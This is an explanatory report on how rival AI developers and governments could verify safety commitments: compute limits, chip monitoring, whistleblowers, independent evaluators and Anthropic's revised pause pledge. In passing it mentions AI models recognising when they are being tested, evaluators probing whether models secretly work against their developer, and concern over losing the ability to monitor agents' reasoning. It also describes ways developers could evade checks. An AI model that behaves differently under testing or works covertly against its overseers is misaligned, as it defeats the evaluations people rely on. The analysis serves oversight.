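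| Chips | Power | 10^26 operations | A ninth as many | How visible is the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Very visible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 32 days | Satellites can usually find it by its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 11 months | Its cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9 years | It fits in a shipping container |

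With today's algorithms, anyone who cheats has to choose between speed and secrecy. A run on 100,000 chips might start and finish between two monthly inspections, but the site draws as much power as a small city, which is hard to hide. A run on 10,000 chips needs a much less conspicuous site, but it gives rivals more than nine months to notice. If they need to discover a breach within six months, as in the earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they have time to do so before the run finishes. A run on 1,000 chips would take so long that the model would be badly out of date by the end.

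The evidence that satellites can detect data centres as small as 10 megawatts is thin, because it comes from a single analysis of satellite images. That analysis found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A developer that was cheating would also try to hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that verifiers can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Splitting a training run among several small sites would make each one harder to see, which is another reason to track chips rather than buildings.

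### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could use about 1.1×10^25 operations to match a model that once took 10^26. A group of 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days instead of 289, and a group of 1,000 could do so in 11 months instead of eight years. A developer could also obey the original limit and openly train a model that would previously have required nine times the computation allowed.

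Keeping capabilities constant would mean lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve. Smaller sites could then exceed it, and the verifier would eventually have to search for buildings that look like any other. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the strict limits in proposed treaties already range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A thousand chips would exceed the lowest limit in 29 days, while 100,000 chips would need 289 days to exceed the highest.

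A developer can also make a model more capable without a large training run. Ansari lists several ways, including copying abilities from a larger model into a smaller one, training a finished model further, and letting the model do more computation each time it answers. A limit on training also needs rules for these methods, which all require less equipment than training from scratch. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

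A longer pause also gives the leading country less time to discover a breach and respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that keep installing chips during a pause, so one that secretly resumes development can advance faster than it could have at the start. In Gan's example, the lagging country is six months behind when the pause begins and would then need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

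As the response time gets shorter, deterring a breach takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In the example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. These dates assume that computing power doubles every six months, so they aren't forecasts. But the same problem will arise in any pause that lets developers keep adding chips, so a verifier that is fast enough in the first year may be too slow by the third.

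### What are the known chips doing?

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers are technical ways to find out how a developer uses the chips it has declared. The first relies on security features built into the chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a record of each job, including the code and data used and the resulting model. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data.

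This layer could eventually be the most precise, but its security is poor. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Software updates often can't fix hardware flaws, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari adds that Confidential Computing on AI chips doesn't yet support jobs that use several chips at once, while frontier training runs use thousands.

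The second and third layers attach separate devices to the chips, so the chips doing the work don't also have to verify it. In the second layer, a network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips. A trusted computer then compares the sample with what the declared job should have produced. The tapped data includes some of a developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to inspect the tap's design, take apart a random selection of the devices, and physically limit what the rest could transmit. A tap is useless if the chips encrypt their traffic and the developer won't share the key. It may also be too far from the chips to capture most of the traffic, and tapping every connection would require redesigned hardware.

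Sensors in the third layer measure power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, which reveal much less about how a model works. The verifier looks for a declared job that took suspiciously long or used more power than it needed, since either could mean the chips were also doing something else. These estimates have a margin of error that can hide a small breach. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Classifiers that use several kinds of measurement have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari notes that this was on cooperative cloud systems and that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against developers who disguise their work.

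Sensors work best together with re-running, which tests whether the developer's account of a job is true. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and records which data it used next. The verifier later picks some of the intervals between copies at random, repeats the training for each, and checks whether the results approximately match. If the developer has faked 5 percent of the intervals and repeating a fake always exposes it, checking 59 intervals gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one fake. If it has faked only 1 percent, the verifier needs to check 299. These numbers hardly depend on the length of the run, so the verifier may have to repeat only a tiny part of it.

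Re-running exposes more information than any of the sensors do, because the verifier needs the model, the data and the code. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a small data centre that both sides guard. The developer controls what information leaves the building, and the verifier makes sure that the computers inside report their results accurately. Nobody has built such a facility for this purpose, and Scher and Thiergart say that building one would be difficult. A developer could also construct false records that pass the test, so researchers are working on further checks to detect fakes. Even perfect re-running shows only that the declared work took place, so the verifier still needs chip accounting to rule out other work.

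A verifier may not need to see a data centre's code to keep it from training large models. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything outside it. Each group could serve users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. They consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology, though the verifier would also need physical access to make sure nobody adds faster connections.

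Ansari is more doubtful, because researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, across continents on ordinary internet links. These models are small by frontier standards, so the limit would still be an obstacle today, but it would need regular review, like a limit on computation.

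### Are the safety tests genuine?

Developers could also promise to run certain tests before releasing a model. To verify this, the tested model must be the one that users will get, the verifier must not be able to steal it, and the developer must not be able to tamper with the tests. Confidential Computing could help with all three, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

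A genuine test result can still be misleading. Scher and Thiergart say that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, and newer models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them. A verifier may therefore be able to prove that a developer ran a test as promised without being able to show that the model is safe, and better chip security wouldn't solve this problem.

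### Can anyone verify a limit on AI research?

The commitments that matter most for slowing recursive self-improvement are the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for checking them, but Scher is unsure how well they would work. According to earlier research he cites, developing about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the example training run, and eight H100s could do it in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

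The verifier has a better chance of detecting a secret algorithm when the developer tries to use it. Many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so the developer eventually has to test them at scale, and the verifier knows about its largest data centres. Scher suggests having software review the code for every large training run there and flag methods that nobody knew before the agreement. A secret team could still invent a new algorithm, but using it in those data centres would risk exposing the project.

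A promise not to use a model to build its successor is hard to verify because the work can happen on the same chips that serve users, and much of it looks like ordinary programming. AI companies already scan requests to their models and block prohibited ones, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily scan for AI research too. Software could report only suspicious cases, so rivals wouldn't need to read anyone's code. It is much harder to prove to an outsider that every request went through the scanner, or that nobody disguised the research as something permitted.

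When an AI model does the work of a research team, fewer employees know about a breach and could report it, but a verifier can watch AI systems much more closely than it could decently watch people. A verifier could also test each company's models regularly for sudden, unexplained improvements. Scher regards such an improvement only as a reason to investigate, because researchers can't yet predict well how much a given amount of computation and data should improve a model.

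Companies that want to slow down would do better to make promises whose violation would leave physical traces. A promise not to train a model above a certain size before next summer is cruder than a promise not to let AI accelerate research by more than a certain amount, and it restricts some harmless work. But a rival has a reasonable chance of finding out whether the company kept it.

### What employees know

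The other three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes encourage employees to report breaches, interviewers look for inconsistencies in what employees say, and intelligence agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new hardware and can reveal almost any kind of breach, including secret research. They also strengthen the technical layers, because tampering with chips or sensors usually requires accomplices who might talk.

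Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 from OpenAI, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would report it. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18 percent. Real employees influence one another, and a company planning to cheat would choose people it trusted, so the true chances are probably lower. Small, loyal teams are the main weakness of relying on employees to report breaches, and automation makes such teams more practical.

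Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their company declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting them read some of the company's claims in confidence and meet verifiers regularly in person, so that the company can't easily cut off contact. Scher points to the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Both interviewers and whistleblowers could give away trade secrets, but agreeing on narrow questions in advance would reduce that risk.

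Spying works without the other side's cooperation, but a company can't lawfully tap a rival's phones or break into its computers. Companies that make an agreement with each other can therefore use at most five of the six layers of verification, unless a government shares what its agencies discover.

### What could start now?

Ansari's April 2026 review finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Verifiers can already use cloud companies' billing records, measure the power use of whole facilities and inspect sites. Reliable meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. One estimate he cites gives 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip methods and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, work begun in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

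Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, mainly because their approach doesn't require new chips. They would install special-purpose verification hardware in existing data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides could trust. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of attached device could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Someone would still have to make and install it in enormous numbers. Baker and colleagues expect that the smallest margins of error would require a sensor or tap for every chip, which means millions of devices.

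Governments could first practise verification on AI chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check where exported chips go, who uses them and what for, and suggests that the same methods could later support international agreements. Comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business is a relatively well-established method and not invasive. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies give each customer is new and more invasive.

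Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can often make up for missing technology. An embedded evaluator who can read code, look at job records and talk to engineers could answer many of the questions that governments would need new hardware to answer about each other. Rival companies willing to admit such evaluators could begin verification without waiting for better chips, though they would rely more on the evaluators' discretion and the accuracy of the records.

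### Most alarms may be false

Even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. Suppose a verifier runs 1,000 checks, and 10 of them involve real breaches. If the method detects 90 percent of breaches, it catches nine. If it also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 990 checks, it produces about 50 false alarms. Only nine of the roughly 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, are then real.

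If each monthly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and rivals treat every alarm as proof of a breach, an honest developer has a better than even chance of being falsely accused at least once within 14 months. If the agreed response to a breach is for everyone to resume racing, the agreement would probably collapse in little more than a year even if nobody cheated.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applying another check of the same accuracy to the 59 alarms would leave about eight real breaches and two or three false alarms, so about 77 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two checks together would miss about two breaches in ten instead of one. Two power sensors that misread the same unusual but permitted job are little better than one, which is a good reason to follow up a sensor reading with interviews or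 a re-run.

These error rates are invented, and for some methods nobody knows the real ones. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly identifies training. Until someone measures this on real data centres, developers can't know how much to trust an alarm.

Baker and colleagues recommend responding to an unclear finding in steps. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the case, and then demand more intrusive checks limited to the suspicious activity. If doubts remained, it could ask the developer to switch off the chips in question temporarily, or impose a partial penalty. Each step takes time, so the agreement needs deadlines. Developers can agree on the steps and deadlines in advance, but if one developer still says an odd power reading came from a faulty cooling system and its rivals still think it came from a secret training run, somebody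 has to decide who is right.

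## Who should appoint and pay the people who check?

Suppose a company's evaluator looks into the odd power reading and reports that a faulty cooling system did cause it. If the company chose the evaluator, pays it and can replace it, rivals have good reason to doubt the report even if it is true, because a cheating company would have looked for a lenient evaluator.

The assurance problem described earlier shows how much this doubt matters. A developer would hold back only if it was at least 67 percent confident that its rival was doing the same. Suppose it is 60 percent confident before it reads the evaluator's report, and believes that the evaluator always clears a company that has kept its promise. If it thinks the evaluator would also clear one in ten companies that cheated, a clean report raises its confidence to 94 percent and it holds back. If it thinks the evaluator would clear eight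 in ten, a clean report raises its confidence only to 65 percent and it keeps racing. Even an excellent evaluator would not change that decision if the developer couldn't tell that the evaluator was reliable.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it.

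### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court scheme has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

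The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it hardly used the audits because it didn't believe them.

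The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
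4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the readings they reported were 50 to 70 percent higher. The plants then cut their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

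Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so choosing more honest auditors doesn't explain the improvement. An evaluator's good reputation is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because a firm that reports honestly can become lenient when its incentives change.

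Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency however often someone repeats their readings. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Gujarat, for one, had a regulator that punished plants, while AI developers with no governing body would have only their rivals' reactions to fear.

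### A small institution for appointing evaluators

If AI evaluators respond to the same incentives, developers who want to trust reports about one another need a third party to appoint and pay the evaluators. Five developers could set up a small institution by contract. Each would pay it a fixed fee, whatever the evaluators found, and admit whichever team it sent. Its staff would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them, and have a second team repeat some of their work. The staff wouldn't decide how much computing power a developer could use or punish anyone for using too much.

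This institution would have some authority, because a developer would have to admit a team it would rather keep out. But each developer would have agreed to that when it signed, so the institution would be much smaller than a governing body. It also could not check a developer that refused to join. Anthropic accepts part of the argument, since it wrote in a blog post quoted by CNBC that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

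Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and that pool is still small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. If five developers each admitted two teams of six, they would need 60 people. The pool could grow quickly, because METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

Developers would also worry about an evaluator that had seen the secrets of all their rivals. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and probed METR's public systems for weaknesses in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case, but an evaluator with access to every frontier developer would be a much more attractive target. The institution could assign each evaluator to one developer for a fixed period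 and require a gap before it moved to another.

The evaluator METR has already worked with several rival developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR gave each company a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report itself. An institution could make such assessments regular and stop developers from dropping out when they expect bad results.

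Repeating an evaluator's work would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. A second team could run the same test on a saved copy of a model, or read a random sample of the same incident logs. But it couldn't measure whether a model's overall risk is low, because experts can disagree about the same evidence. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore work better for tests than for broad judgements about safety.

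### What have Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to?

Embedded evaluation began at Anthropic about a month after Amodei promised it. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

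OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase of its agreement covers no other runs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether finished models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies with the clearest publishing terms.

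| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Its own findings, though Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, to see whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
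| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some of what it learns, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord calls for companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it doesn't require employee-level access.

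NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

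Both companies chose their own evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, also evaluates Anthropic's models. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

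An evaluator that takes no payment from a company can still depend on it. METR needs access to frontier models to do its work, and a company that disliked its reports could invite another evaluator instead. Central funding would solve only part of this problem unless the company also lost the power to choose its evaluator.

### Can rivals see what the evaluators find?

Under the terms made public so far, rivals learn only what the public learns. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The company can't veto METR's findings, as Amodei had promised, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Apollo says OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

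A recent review shows how much a company can still withhold. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of about twice the earlier rate of model improvement, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

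Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that explaining exactly what was behind the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He described this review as separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will treat their reports. The same conflict between secrecy and outside checking will arise whenever a safety finding depends on a valuable research method.

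When rivals can't see the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so it matters more who appointed the evaluator. The small institution could help by sending a second evaluator to read the full report in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Rivals would then have two opinions without seeing the confidential evidence.

METR's record offers some reassurance that an evaluator can be critical of the company that chose it. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic kept working with METR after that review. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning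 threshold. METR's record is weaker evidence about how a company with more to hide would behave, since that company could choose a less critical evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed he was really fired for warning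 that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three fired researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and it has repeatedly denied punishing them for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders decide between the two accounts.

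The dismissals could make checks less reliable even if OpenAI is right about what the researchers did. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know which conversations could lead to dismissal will probably say less to an evaluator. Written rules on what employees can discuss would protect those who follow them and make a real leak easier to prove. In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

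OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo gives OpenAI considerable control over what Apollo can report from employees' statements. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the report's conclusions. An employee's tip can help Apollo find a problem, but Apollo may need other evidence before it can publish what the problem is.

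### Would accreditation make evaluators independent?

California has passed two laws on who can check AI systems. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bills by the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them in September.

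In 2025, the policy nonprofit Fathom proposed that a government license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and start approving whatever they were shown. Two members of Congress included the same kind of organisation in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced in July.

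Accreditation can exclude evaluators who are unqualified or have an obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator that could lose its licence or registration would also have a reason not to file false reports. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates, and many of their reports were still false. If companies can choose and pay any evaluator on an approved list, evaluators still have a reason to compete by being lenient.

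The California laws also seem to let companies decide whether to use a verification organisation at all, since Newsom's advisers recommended in November that the state make independent verification compulsory. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But developers will commission these audits themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did.

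A registry would give the state a list of qualified auditors. At little extra cost, the state could then strengthen the system by assigning auditors to developers at random and paying them from a fee that every developer must pay. The Standards Authority that AI developers are planning would also accredit auditors, so it could do the same for its members.

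## Have AI developers kept the commitments they already made?

Embedded evaluators only started work in October 2026, but frontier developers had been making public promises about safety since 2023. Hardly anyone outside the companies could check those promises, so the developers' record is evidence of what promises achieve with little verification. The companies did much of what they promised, especially where the public could see it. But the most demanding promise was Anthropic's pledge to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and Anthropic withdrew that pledge before having to act on it.

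### What companies promised in 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share what they learned about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who found security flaws. The other four commitments covered ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can do, research on harm to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

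The commitments were loosely worded. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it didn't cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither the White House nor the companies set up a way to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed the 16 companies by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point for each yes they could support with its own published documents. They excluded leaks, press reports and anything that appeared after 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the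 rest.

The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

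Companies did best at identifying AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 percent. Companies that made no such content got the points automatically, which raised the average, but the eight that did make it still averaged 84 percent. The lowest average was 17 percent, for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero there and none got full marks. The second-lowest was 34 percent, for the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws.

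All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models. The evidence is therefore clearest for commitments that companies benefit from publicizing, but they may have kept others without showing it.

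### Why silence doesn't prove a breach

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and some had good reasons not to. A company that explains exactly how it guards its weights helps thieves, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Some signatories develop few models, so they had few weights to protect.

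A high score doesn't prove compliance either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. The commitment set no required level of protection, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

A rival faces the same uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a company protects its weights properly. If three in ten companies with proper protection publish evidence of it, and companies without it can't produce any, a company's silence would lower the rival's estimate only to 51 percent. If nine in ten published evidence, silence would lower the estimate to 13 percent. A duty to publish evidence would therefore let rivals learn more from a company's silence.

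Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report what they did within about six months of signing. Some companies describe their own compliance. Anthropic's page *Voluntary commitments*, for example, lists its testing methods and the outside organisations that have evaluated its models. But this is the company's own account, and a rival who doubts the company would want someone else to confirm it.

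### From Seoul to a changing policy

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These centered on safety frameworks, documents in which companies explain how they will identify and reduce the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic had published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

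The Seoul commitments don't fully explain why companies adopted frameworks, because Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months of its own. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it, and the company can also rewrite it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists past revisions that show how much a company can change a promise without breaking it. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the number of months of further training that could accumulate before it had to repeat a full risk assessment. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level in advance. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

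Anthropic gave reasons for all three changes. It said, for example, that frequent deadlines had forced its staff to run tests when they could have been improving them. The changes may well have been good decisions, but a company deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on a rival's promise if the rival can revise it whenever it finds a good reason to.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most important revision took effect on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. In the new version, any promise to delay depends on Anthropic's competitors.

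The new promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether a model could make it possible to achieve in one year what would take two at the 2018–2024 rate of progress. Its appendix on competitors promises a delay only in the first two cases in the table.

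| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| None of them will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All those with such a model, or close to one, can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
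| One of them has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| One of them is close behind or ahead, and careless | No promise to delay |
| It can't tell what they are doing | To use its best judgement |

Even a leader's promise to delay may not last long. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers any lead of at least two months significant. If it stops completely and its rivals continue at their current speed, its promise expires after four months, whether or not it has made the model safe.

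Anthropic's main reason for the change was what it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

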